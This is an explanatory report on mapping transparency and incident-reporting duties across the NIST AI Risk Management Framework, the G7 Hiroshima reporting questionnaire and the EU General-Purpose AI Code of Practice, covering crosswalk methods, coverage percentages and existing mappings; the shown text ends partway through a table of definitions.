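# Mapping AI transparency and reporting rules across the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the G7 Hiroshima reporting framework and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

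## The three frameworks and where they came from

A crosswalk is a table that matches the elements of one framework to those of another. Better versions also label the kind of match. Companies and public bodies use crosswalks when several sets of rules cover the same activity, so that a team can find every rule to which a finished piece of work is relevant. AI governance needs them because three instruments now ask developers of advanced systems to document what they build and report on its risks: the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the reporting framework that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

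A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, usually deals with all three frameworks at once. The EU's AI Act binds any provider that places such a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and the EU Code is the main route for showing compliance. American trade associations, including those for banks and software firms that buy and resell AI, treat the NIST framework as the common vocabulary for AI risk. The G7 governments invite developers to fill in the Hiroshima questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. OpenAI, for instance, sat on the task force behind the Hiroshima questionnaire, pledged to answer its second version and signed the EU Code.

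A crosswalk puts provisions on the same subject, such as incident reporting, in one row. In the NIST framework, MANAGE 4.3 covers telling the relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors. The fourth of the G7's Hiroshima actions is to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents. Under the EU Code, developers of the most capable models commit to reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Sharing a row doesn't mean that one report could serve for all three, because the readers and legal consequences differ. Those differences go back to how each instrument came about.

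### The NIST framework

NIST is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Congress directed it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to write a risk framework for AI. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the agency gathered responses to a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It released the framework on 26 January 2023.

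Part 1 of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* explains how an organisation can think about AI risk and lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, transparency and the management of harmful bias. Part 2 contains the Core, the part that crosswalks draw on. The Core has four functions, divided into categories and then into numbered subcategories, the smallest units of the framework. Its tables list 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

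| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles, accountability, suppliers | 6 | 19 | GOVERN 1.1: the organisation understands and documents the legal requirements on its AI |
| Map | Purpose, context and likely impacts of a system | 5 | 18 | MAP 2.2: it documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output |
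| Measure | Testing, metrics, tracking of risks over time | 4 | 22 | MEASURE 2.7: it evaluates and documents security and resilience |
| Manage | Priorities, responses, recovery, communication | 4 | 13 | MANAGE 4.3: it communicates incidents and errors and documents how it handled them |

The Govern function applies across the whole organisation and at every stage, while an organisation can apply the other three functions to one system at a time. The subcategories describe results but not how to achieve them. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a fixed order. Several subcategories call for documentation, but the framework does not specify its form, length or audience. NIST does not collect reports under the framework or certify anyone. A company can therefore say that it follows the framework while giving outsiders very little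 to inspect, which is the main difficulty in comparing the framework with a questionnaire or a legal code.

The NIST framework shares some origins with the other two through the OECD. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system in part from the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, and also took from the OECD the term "AI actors" for the people and organisations involved. The OECD now runs the Hiroshima questionnaire, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows a later OECD text. Anyone mapping the three therefore starts from similar ideas of what an AI system is, even where the duties have little in common.

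NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the Core to a particular setting. The most important for frontier developers is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), released on 26 July 2024 in response to an executive order by President Biden. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, confabulation (confident false output), and risks to data privacy, information security and intellectual property. It lists just over 200 suggested actions for these risks, each tied to a subcategory of the Core. For example, action GV-1.1-001, under GOVERN 1.1, is to align the development and use of generative AI with applicable law. The Profile omits some subcategories, so a crosswalk based on it will cover fewer of them than one based on the full framework. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January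 2025, but the Profile stayed on NIST's list of current guidance.

The Core is now under revision. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The change appears to affect only a few passages, but some of them are in the Core. All of GOVERN 3, for instance, is about diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. The instruction names the framework but not the Generative AI Profile, although three of the Profile's twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impact) are close to the topics to be removed. If NIST deletes a category and renumbers those that follow, every existing crosswalk that cites subcategories by number will need correcting, even for parts of the framework whose meaning has not changed.

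On 12 February 2026 a group of trade associations wrote to Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, to lobby against a larger rewrite and ask him to keep the framework's "core structure and functions". BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026) lists ten signatories, including the Business Software Alliance and associations for banks, carmakers, and cable and wireless companies, while ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) gives the number as nine. The associations argued that the framework gives companies a common language, that it works across jurisdictions, and that their members have invested heavily in putting it into practice. They did not oppose the "targeted modifications". Their members also gain from a framework that remains voluntary, so the letter is better evidence that companies have widely built on the framework than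 that it controls risk well.

Ten months later, version 1.0 is still in use. NIST described it as "being revised" on its page *AI Risk Management Framework* in June 2026 and repeated this on its resource centre in August. As far as public reporting shows, no revised text had appeared by late November 2026. NIST has meanwhile kept adding documents around the old Core. It issued a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026 and draft templates for public-facing AI documentation in July, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

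The terminology has also changed. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers websites, reports and policy documents but does not require agencies to alter earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents. For now it defines the new terms by the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, but that may change. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that could widen or replace the existing one.

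NIST already uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in new material. Its long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had taken that title by 30 September 2026, though it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under the old name. A NIST (2026) bulletin of 9 November announced a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine-learning systems. The agency's AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Anyone matching American documents to European ones now has to search for both terms, and a revised framework may well appear under a different name.

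### The Hiroshima framework

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU taking part) began the Hiroshima AI Process, a joint effort to set expectations for advanced AI while binding law was still years away. Its main product for developers was the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which the leaders agreed in October 2023. The Code is voluntary and consists of eleven actions. In shortened form, organisations that develop advanced AI systems should:

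1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before and after release;
2. find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after deployment;
3. report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate;
4. work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia;
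5. develop, apply and disclose policies for governance and risk management, including privacy policies;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats;
7. deploy reliable ways to mark and trace AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where technically feasible;
8. prioritise research that reduces societal, safety and security risks;
9. prioritise systems that address major world problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education;
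10. support the development and adoption of international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property in the data they use.

Actions 1 to 6 cover much the same topics as any corporate risk programme. Action 9 differs because it concerns what a developer should choose to build.

The Code had no mechanism for checking whether anyone followed it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7's digital ministers asked the OECD to devise one, first in the Trento Declaration, and the leaders backed the idea in their Apulia communiqué that June. According to the OECD, a pilot ran in mid-2024, and the design drew on governments, companies, academia and civil society. The task force that informed the questionnaire had 17 members, 14 of them companies or parts of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other three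 were a German research centre, a French testing laboratory and SaferAI, a French non-profit. So the firms that would answer the questions had a large role in framing them. That probably helped participation, but it is also a reason not to treat the questions as independently set.

Version 1 of the Hiroshima framework opened on 7 February 2025. It put 39 questions under seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risk;
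- managing risk and securing information;
- transparency about advanced systems;
- organisational governance and incident management;
- content authentication and provenance;
- research and investment in safety;
- advancing human and global interests.

The themes regroup the eleven actions, so a crosswalk can use either the actions or the questions as its rows, and the two choices give tables with quite different levels of detail. Organisations answer the questions online in their own words. The first responses, from 19 companies, appeared on the OECD's website in April 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the OECD analysed them in a study later that year. Twenty-five is a modest number for a scheme open to developers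 worldwide, and participation was voluntary even for members of the G7's own task force.

Version 2.0 was launched in Paris on 28 May 2026, on the sidelines of a G7 ministerial meeting. The OECD (2026) piloted it with organisations from seven countries and aimed it at a wider group of respondents, especially small and medium-sized firms. The questionnaire now distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put a finished system to use), so that each can concentrate on the questions for its own role. The OECD also describes the format as simpler and more structured. The update covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Respondents that already use a tool or metric from the OECD's catalogue can refer to its entry there.

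The OECD's launch announcement doesn't give the total number of questions in version 2.0. A total would mean less than it did for version 1, because the relevant questions now depend on the respondent's role. A crosswalk table keyed to the 39 original questions needs redoing, but one keyed to the eleven actions in the Code of Conduct still holds, because both versions follow that code.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under the new version when it opened. They include Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, alongside many small French companies and at least one school. Anthropic, Google and Meta, all members of the original task force, are not on the list. Pledges at launch are weak evidence of who will report, since companies may report without having pledged or fail to report after pledging. The OECD accepts reports at any time and invites yearly updates. It set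 a deadline of 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next analytical review.

### The EU Code

The EU Code exists because of a binding law. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Article 53 applies to nearly all of them, with some relief for open-source models. It obliges a provider to:

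- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model;
- maintain a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, which the Act identifies largely by the computing power used to train them. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

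These articles are short and can leave a provider unsure what would satisfy them, so the Act provides for codes of practice. Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU adopts harmonised standards, the detailed technical norms that usually serve this purpose in European product law. A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties and has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets them. Under the Code's terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

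The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code, which began with a meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, chaired or vice-chaired the four working groups. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and rights holders' groups could comment. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance.

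The Code has twelve commitments in three chapters, and ten of them are in the third. The transparency chapter has one commitment, which is to document the model, keep the record up to date and pass the relevant parts to the AI Office and to downstream providers. Its main tool is the Model Documentation Form, a template that lists what a provider must record and who may receive each item. The copyright chapter also has one commitment, which is to have a copyright policy, with measures on lawful web crawling, infringing output, complaints and respect for rights holders' machine-readable refusals. These two chapters address Article 53, except for the public summary of training content, for which the Commission issued a separate template.

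The other ten commitments make up the safety and security chapter, which answers to Article 55 and concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to:

1. adopt a safety and security framework that sets out how they will manage systemic risk;
2. identify the systemic risks of a model;
3. analyse them;
4. decide whether they are acceptable;
5. apply safety mitigations;
6. apply security mitigations;
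7. give the AI Office a Model Report on this work before placing the model on the market;
8. allocate responsibility for systemic risk within the company;
9. track and report serious incidents;
10. keep further documentation and publish summaries where necessary.

The EU Code follows the steps a company takes to handle a risk, from finding it to reporting on it. This order resembles the NIST sequence of Map, Measure and Manage, with Govern applying throughout. However, the Code requires signatories to produce specific documents for a specific authority, which no part of the NIST framework does.

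Companies can sign individual chapters of the Code. When the Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, just over two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any chapter. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the initial list. Meta still falls under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act for any model that meets their terms, so a crosswalk that maps only the Code would leave out Meta's obligations.

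The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, only since 2 August 2026. For the year in between, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Code, published in July 2025, has therefore been in use under an enforceable law for only a few months, whereas companies have had almost four years to build the NIST framework into their procedures.

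### The three instruments side by side

| | NIST framework | Hiroshima framework | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce | OECD, at the request of the G7 | Independent experts, under the European Commission's AI Office |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Act duties behind it bind signatories and non-signatories alike |
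| Addressee | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Developers, application developers and deployers of advanced AI | Providers of general-purpose AI models; the safety chapter only for models with systemic risk |
| Output | The organisation's own records, in any form | Questionnaire answers that the OECD publishes | Model Documentation Form, copyright policy, safety framework, Model Reports and incident reports |
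| Current version | 1.0 (January 2023), under revision; Generative AI Profile (July 2024) | 2.0 (May 2026) | July 2025 text; Commission enforcement of the Act's duties since August 2026 |

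## How a crosswalk is built and how much overlap it finds

These documents differ too much in legal force, addressee and output to match as wholes, so a crosswalk compares them piece by piece. Its builder must decide what counts as a piece and what counts as a match, and those decisions largely determine how much overlap the crosswalk shows.

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for building a crosswalk in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477). They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents but think it should work for other material too. Their main complaint is that many existing mappings show only that two provisions are related. The user can't tell whether the provisions are equivalent, whether one helps to achieve the other, or whether they merely overlap, and so has to read both documents.

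### The steps

Scarfone and colleagues advise writing down, before any mapping begins, who will use the table and why, what kinds of provision it will compare and in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. One sentence can be enough. For the instruments compared here, it might be "Compliance staff at a frontier developer need to know which of the records they keep for the EU Code will help them answer the Hiroshima questionnaire."

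**Unit.** The mapper then chooses which units to compare, for example the NIST framework's subcategories with either the EU Code's commitments or the measures beneath them. Finer units are not always better. For a document with 1,000 detailed provisions under 100 broader ones, mapping all 1,000 may take more time than the mapper has and give users more detail than they want.

Legal texts rarely come already divided into units for comparison. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, grouped the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems into eleven requirements and then divided each one further. Human oversight, for instance, became three sub-requirements with seven checks. They acknowledge that other divisions are possible. A different division would change the number of rows in a crosswalk and therefore any percentage calculated from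 them.

The two versions of the Hiroshima questionnaire show how the unit of comparison can affect a match. In version 1, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, question 1e covered risk metrics, access to channels for reporting incidents, and incentives for people who disclose risks. A mapper who paired it with the EU Code's incident commitment was matching only part of the question. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has a separate question 3 on reporting channels, with four follow-ups, and covers incentives in question 4.

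A mapping from A to B takes each element of A and looks for a counterpart in B. Scarfone and colleagues think the direction often doesn't need to be stated, because it is obvious or the relation has none. That is reasonable for a table of pointers, but an overlap percentage can't be interpreted without a direction. They also suggest checking pairs in the reverse direction, which sometimes reveals relations the mapper missed.

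**Type of relation.** NIST defines four styles, and a mapper can design another if none fits.

| Style | What an entry records | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | That two provisions are related | Related, with no further detail |
| Supportive relation | Whether doing one thing helps to achieve the other | Supports, is supported by, identical, equivalent, contrary, no relationship |
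| Set relation | How far the content of the two provisions coincides | Subset, superset, equal, intersects, no relationship |
| Structural relation | Where a provision sits in a hierarchy | Parent and child |

NIST uses "concept crosswalk" only for the least detailed of the four kinds of mapping, though people commonly call any mapping table a crosswalk. This kind suits a mapper who has little time or only wants to point readers to more information.

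In the supportive style, A supports B if doing A, alone or together with other things, achieves B in whole or in part. The mapper can add one of three properties. A is an *example of* achieving B if there are other ways to do it. A is *integral to* B if achieving B requires A. A *precedes* B if it has to come first but is not part of B.

Set relations need a rationale as well as a label, because two provisions can be similar in one respect and different in another. A syntactic comparison covers the wording, a semantic one the meaning, and a functional one what happens when an organisation carries out the provisions. NIST's cybersecurity framework has an outcome on managing the identities of "authorized devices, users, and processes", and its privacy framework has the same outcome with "individuals" in place of "users". The two outcomes intersect in wording but are equal in meaning, provided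 that "users" in the first framework and "individuals" in the second refer to the same people.

Converting between styles loses information in only one direction. A mapper can turn any table into a bare crosswalk by deleting the labels. Subset, superset and equal also have direct counterparts among the supportive relations, but "intersects" has none, because it means only that two provisions overlap, not how. Someone has to review each intersecting pair again, which matters for the three AI instruments because most of their shared subjects intersect.

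The mapper writes down the reason for each pairing so that others can dispute it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend starting with a representative sample and having other experts review it, to limit individual bias and inconsistency. They also advise recording only the strongest direct relations, since including tenuous ones would make the table too crowded. A mapper who follows that advice will report less overlap than one who records everything, even if they agree on every pair.

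### One row in full

The row on incidents shows how much depends on these choices. Under the first part of MANAGE 4.3, the organisation tells the relevant people about incidents and errors. Under the second, it follows and documents processes for tracking, responding to and recovering from them.

The Hiroshima provision is question 3 of version 2.0, on whether an organisation has mechanisms to receive reports of risks, incidents or vulnerabilities from third parties, or to share such reports with them. The possible answers are yes to both, receiving only, sharing only, no, and not applicable. Organisations that answer yes then indicate which of a dozen groups have access, from supervisory authorities to the general public, and describe how they decide on access, how they share information and what kind they share.

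The EU provision is Commitment 9. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes it as follows. A signatory tracks serious incidents, partly by watching media reports, research papers and incident databases, and gives downstream developers, users and others a way to report them. It also reports to the authorities within set deadlines, covering matters such as the timeline, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action.

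| Pair | Related? | Is one a subset of the other? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 4.3 and Commitment 9 | Yes | Not as a whole; they intersect | No |
| MANAGE 4.3 and question 3 | Yes | No; they intersect | No |
| Question 3 and Commitment 9 | Yes | No; they intersect | No |

So this row is a complete match if the mapper accepts "related" and no match if the mapper requires equivalence. If the test is "subset", the result depends on what the mapper compares. The EU commitment fits inside the NIST subcategory on the events covered, because serious incidents are a subset of "incidents and errors". It does not fit on the required actions, because Commitment 9 has an official recipient, prescribed contents and deadlines, none of which appear in MANAGE 4.3. MANAGE 4.3 also includes telling affected communities, which is not in Commitment 9 as summarised.

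The rationale for a mapping also matters. Question 3 and Commitment 9 intersect in meaning, since both concern receiving and passing on reports. They barely intersect in function, because answering the question produces a published description of a company's practice, while carrying out the commitment produces a report to a regulator about a particular event.

For a compliance team, the supportive style is more useful. A signatory that carries out Commitment 9 has done part of what MANAGE 4.3 describes, so the commitment supports the subcategory as an *example of* achieving it. The signatory can also truthfully answer "yes, both receiving and sharing" to question 3 and fill in much of the follow-up. Answering the questionnaire does not support the commitment in return, because an organisation can complete question 3 by answering "no", and even a full answer would not fulfil any part of Commitment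 9.

The closest pair in this area is Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act and Commitment 9 of the Code, both from the EU regime. Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Commitment 9 sets out one way to do that. Because providers that have not signed the Code may use other adequate means, even this pair should be labelled "supports (example of)" and not "equivalent".

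### Why coverage depends on direction

Coverage from A to B is the share of elements in A that have at least one match in B. Coverage from B to A is calculated from the matched and total elements in B instead, so the two figures can differ widely.

Suppose that framework A is a questionnaire with five questions and framework B is a code with twenty duties. A mapper finds these matches:

| Question in A | Matching duties in B |
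|---|---|
| A1, incidents | B1, B2 |
| A2, testing | B3, B4 |
| A3, security | B5 |
| A4, management | B6 |
| A5, benefits to society | none |

Four of the five questions have a match, so coverage from A to B is 80%. In the same table, only six of the twenty duties have a match, so coverage from B to A is 30%. A company that complied with the code would have something to write under four of the five questions, but a company that had answered all five would have touched on only six of the duties.

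The figures also depend on how finely each document is divided. If the drafters of A split the question on benefits to society into three, coverage from A to B falls to four in seven, or 57%, although the content has not changed. Coverage changes too with how close a match must be to count. If only A1 and A2 correspond closely to their duties, 40% of the questions have a strong match and 80% have some match. A broad question is easy to match, so a short, general document will usually look well covered by a long, detailed one.

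### Going through an ISO standard

Companies that deal with many frameworks can map each one to a common standard instead of comparing every pair. For six frameworks, this takes six tables instead of fifteen. The usual candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, against which independent bodies can certify a company. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), it was published in December 2023 and has an annex of 38 controls.

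Chaining two tables through a hub can create matches that don't exist. Suppose provision A is "tell affected users about incidents", provision B is "report incidents to the regulator", and the hub standard is "inform interested parties about incidents", meaning users, customers and regulators. A and B are both subsets of the standard, but a company could do one and neglect the other completely. If both tables are bare crosswalks, chaining them will still produce a match between A and B.

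Some mappings can be safely chained when their relation types are recorded. If A is a subset of the standard and the standard is a subset of B, on the same rationale, then A is a subset of B. No such conclusion follows if A and B each intersect the standard, or if both are subsets of the same control. Scarfone and colleagues also warn that A may support B in a different way than B supports C, since each table has its own purpose and assumptions.

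The existing crosswalk between the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 has this problem. NIST hosts the crosswalk, which Microsoft provided based on the final draft of the ISO standard. Each of the 72 NIST subcategories has at least one ISO entry beside it, and all 38 ISO controls appear in the table. So by the loosest test, each document covers the other completely. But the table doesn't give relation types or reasons, and some of the pairs are hard to explain.

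The table lists the standard's "Communication of incidents" control (B.8.4) beside three subcategories: GOVERN 4.3, on testing, identifying incidents and sharing information; MEASURE 3.3, on feedback from users and affected communities; and MEASURE 2.1, on documenting test sets and metrics. The control does not appear beside MANAGE 4.3, where one would expect it. The entries there cover management reviews, information for interested parties, and operation and monitoring.

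If a mapper links the EU Code's Commitment 9 to B.8.4, the natural choice, and follows the table back to the NIST framework, they reach two sensible subcategories and one that has little to do with incidents, but they miss MANAGE 4.3. Going through operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6) would reach MANAGE 4.3, but the table also lists that control beside 14 other subcategories, including the one on decommissioning AI systems, so the mapper would link incident reporting to a fifth of the NIST framework.

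The table also has simpler errors. It labels B.2.2 "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another, and it lists GOVERN 5.2 twice with different entries. A reviewer checking a sample of rows would probably catch these. The table is still a useful index to the standard for someone who will read both texts, but it isn't reliable enough to use in a chain of crosswalks.

### Existing mappings

NIST keeps a public list of mappings that others have submitted, along with a few of its own. On 27 June 2026 NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* showed the following, apart from one superseded entry:

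| Counterpart to the NIST framework | Provider | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Microsoft | not given |
| ISO/IEC 23894, AI risk management (revised) | INCITS, a US standards committee | August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42005, AI impact assessment | INCITS | August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339 | INCITS | April 2024 |
| Singapore's AI Verify testing framework | NIST; for the Generative AI Profile, Singapore's IMDA | October 2023; May 2025 |
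| Korea's guidebook for trustworthy AI | Korea's TTA | December 2024 |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | Japan's AI Safety Institute | April 2024 (terms); September 2024 (concepts) |
| BSA's framework for trust in AI | BSA | April 2023 |
| A taxonomy of trustworthiness | University of California, Berkeley | December 2023 |
| OECD Recommendation, proposed AI Act and two US documents | NIST | January 2023 |

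Japan's institute mapped terminology first and concepts five months later. That order makes sense because judging whether two provisions mean the same thing requires knowing whether their terms do.

NIST lists a mapping only if the other resource is free to use online, the mapping reflects the NIST framework accurately, and the mapping does not advertise a product or service. Staff check submissions against these conditions, which do not require the mapping to reflect the other document accurately. NIST also states that a listing does not imply endorsement or mean that either document comprehensively covers the other, so a company can't cite the ISO/IEC 42001 table as proof that its certificate satisfies the NIST framework.

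As of that date, the list contained no mapping to the Hiroshima framework or the EU Code. The nearest entry was NIST's January 2023 illustration, which relates the characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's own framework to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The EU adopted the final Act about a year and a half later.

Others have mapped the AI Act, mostly to their own catalogues of controls. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) uses NIST's set relations to map the Act to a private catalogue of security controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025) goes the other way, from the industry group's AI controls to the Act, and grades each as fully, partly or not covered, with a justification. Both show how a company that already uses the catalogue stands in relation to the Act, but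 neither compares the three public instruments with one another.

A more ambitious approach merges the frameworks into one scheme. Dhiman, a technical programme manager writing in August 2026, combined ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act. His taxonomy has eight domains, including data governance, human oversight and lifecycle monitoring, which he expects to remain stable as the rules change. Each domain has an entry from all three sources. Five layers cut across the domains: the purpose of a rule, whom or what it governs, the concept of risk it uses, its controls, and the evidence it produces. A company would keep one library of controls, each linked to its sources and to the documents that serve as evidence for it.

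Dhiman argues that ordinary crosswalks hide differences that no table can remove. The instruments differ in legal force, and an ISO certificate does not by itself show compliance with the Act. The Act regulates AI systems and the companies in particular roles around them, whereas the ISO standard governs how an organisation is managed. The Act classes a system as high-risk largely because its intended purpose is on a list, while a company using the NIST framework measures risk in context. A system can therefore be high-risk in law but fairly low-risk by measurement, and Dhiman recommends that the company record both results instead of averaging them.

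This is a good account of where matches fail, but the taxonomy is of limited use to a frontier developer. Its domain for monitoring and incidents cites Articles 72 and 73 of the Act, which concern high-risk systems, but not Article 55. Nearly all the duties on general-purpose models share a single domain with supply-chain rules. Both worked examples, a clinical tool and a credit-scoring system, are high-risk applications. Dhiman describes the work as conceptual and not yet validated in the field. He also acknowledges that all three instruments deal only partly with general-purpose and agentic AI.

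Merged catalogues also need constant upkeep. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, describes a Canadian vendor's catalogue that combines the NIST framework with federal and provincial rules. It grew from 31 to 57 controls in about a year, partly because of new regulatory findings and new threats.

### The CeSIA mapping

The most directly relevant figures come from the *Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA* (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, which mapped version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire to the EU regime in June 2026. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reported the results in September in a post on the OECD's AI policy site, with the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. According to the post, 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the AI Act or the EU Code covers, and 58% of those have strong or partial alignment.

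Multiplying the two gives about 46% of all questions with strong or partial alignment. Another 34% or so touch on something in the EU regime but align less than partly, and 20% have no counterpart there. Strong and partial matches are counted together, so the share of strong matches must be below 46% and could be much lower. The 80% of questions with any counterpart is close to a count of "related" pairs, the loosest test in the incident row above.

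The mapping runs from the questionnaire to the EU rules, which fits the use Ségerie and Salter have in mind. They argue that a company can draw on evidence it has prepared for the AI Act when it fills in a Hiroshima report, and that a signatory of the Code can reuse much of the same material. The mapping supports this within its scope. How much work it saves is less clear, because a company still has to write a public answer, and the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* told participants to leave out confidential and proprietary data.

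The overlap also depends on which documents are compared. CeSIA compared the questionnaire with the Act and the Code together, so the share of questions with a match in the Code alone can't exceed 80% and is probably lower. For example, questions about labelling AI-generated content may match Article 50 of the Act, which contains transparency duties, but none of the Code's twelve commitments is about labelling. None matches the theme on advancing human and global interests either. The questionnaire and the Code probably overlap most on risk, security, incidents and copyright, which are the Code's own subjects.

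A single question can contain both a match and a mismatch. Question 9A of the OECD questionnaire lists practices for the lawful use of training data. Several resemble measures in the Code's copyright chapter, such as keeping a copyright policy and respecting machine-readable refusals from rights holders. Others, such as "transformative" data preparation and "non-consumptive" use of works, borrow terms from American fair-use law. Two careful mappers could grade that question differently. The overall overlap percentage depends on dozens of such judgements, and on whether the mapper counts question 3 and its four follow-ups as one item or five.

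Version 2.0 recommends different questions for respondents in different roles, so a share calculated over the whole questionnaire may not hold for the questions a frontier developer would answer.

Most importantly, the figures do not measure how much of the EU Code a Hiroshima report covers. As the invented example showed, coverage can be 80% in one direction and far lower in the other. Question 2A, for instance, calls for a brief description of how an organisation decides to deploy a model or system. A mapper could fairly pair it with the Code's Model Report, since both concern the decision to release. But the answer can be a few paragraphs about general procedure, while the Model Report must address the risks of one particular model.

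Measuring the reverse would mean taking each commitment and measure in the Code and checking whether a Hiroshima answer supplies any of the content it requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the Code, but it compares the third draft of the safety and security chapter with the existing commitments and practices of leading AI companies, not with the Hiroshima questionnaire.

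## Who must report, and about what

Provisions in different frameworks can have nearly identical wording but apply to different things. A report under the EU Code covers a model. A Hiroshima report covers an organisation and whichever of its models and products it chooses to describe. Records under the NIST framework mostly cover an AI system in a particular setting and how the organisation manages it.

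### Models, systems and organisations

The AI Act separates models from systems. A model is the trained network, while a system is the working product around it, with an interface, filters and connections to other software. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers only models, but signatories accept that risk assessments should consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can foresee them. A Model Report will therefore contain some information about systems.

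| Term | Source | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | AI Act, Article 3(63) | A model that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many downstream systems; models in pre-market research, development or prototyping are excluded |
| Advanced AI system | Hiroshima Code of Conduct | The most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models and generative systems |
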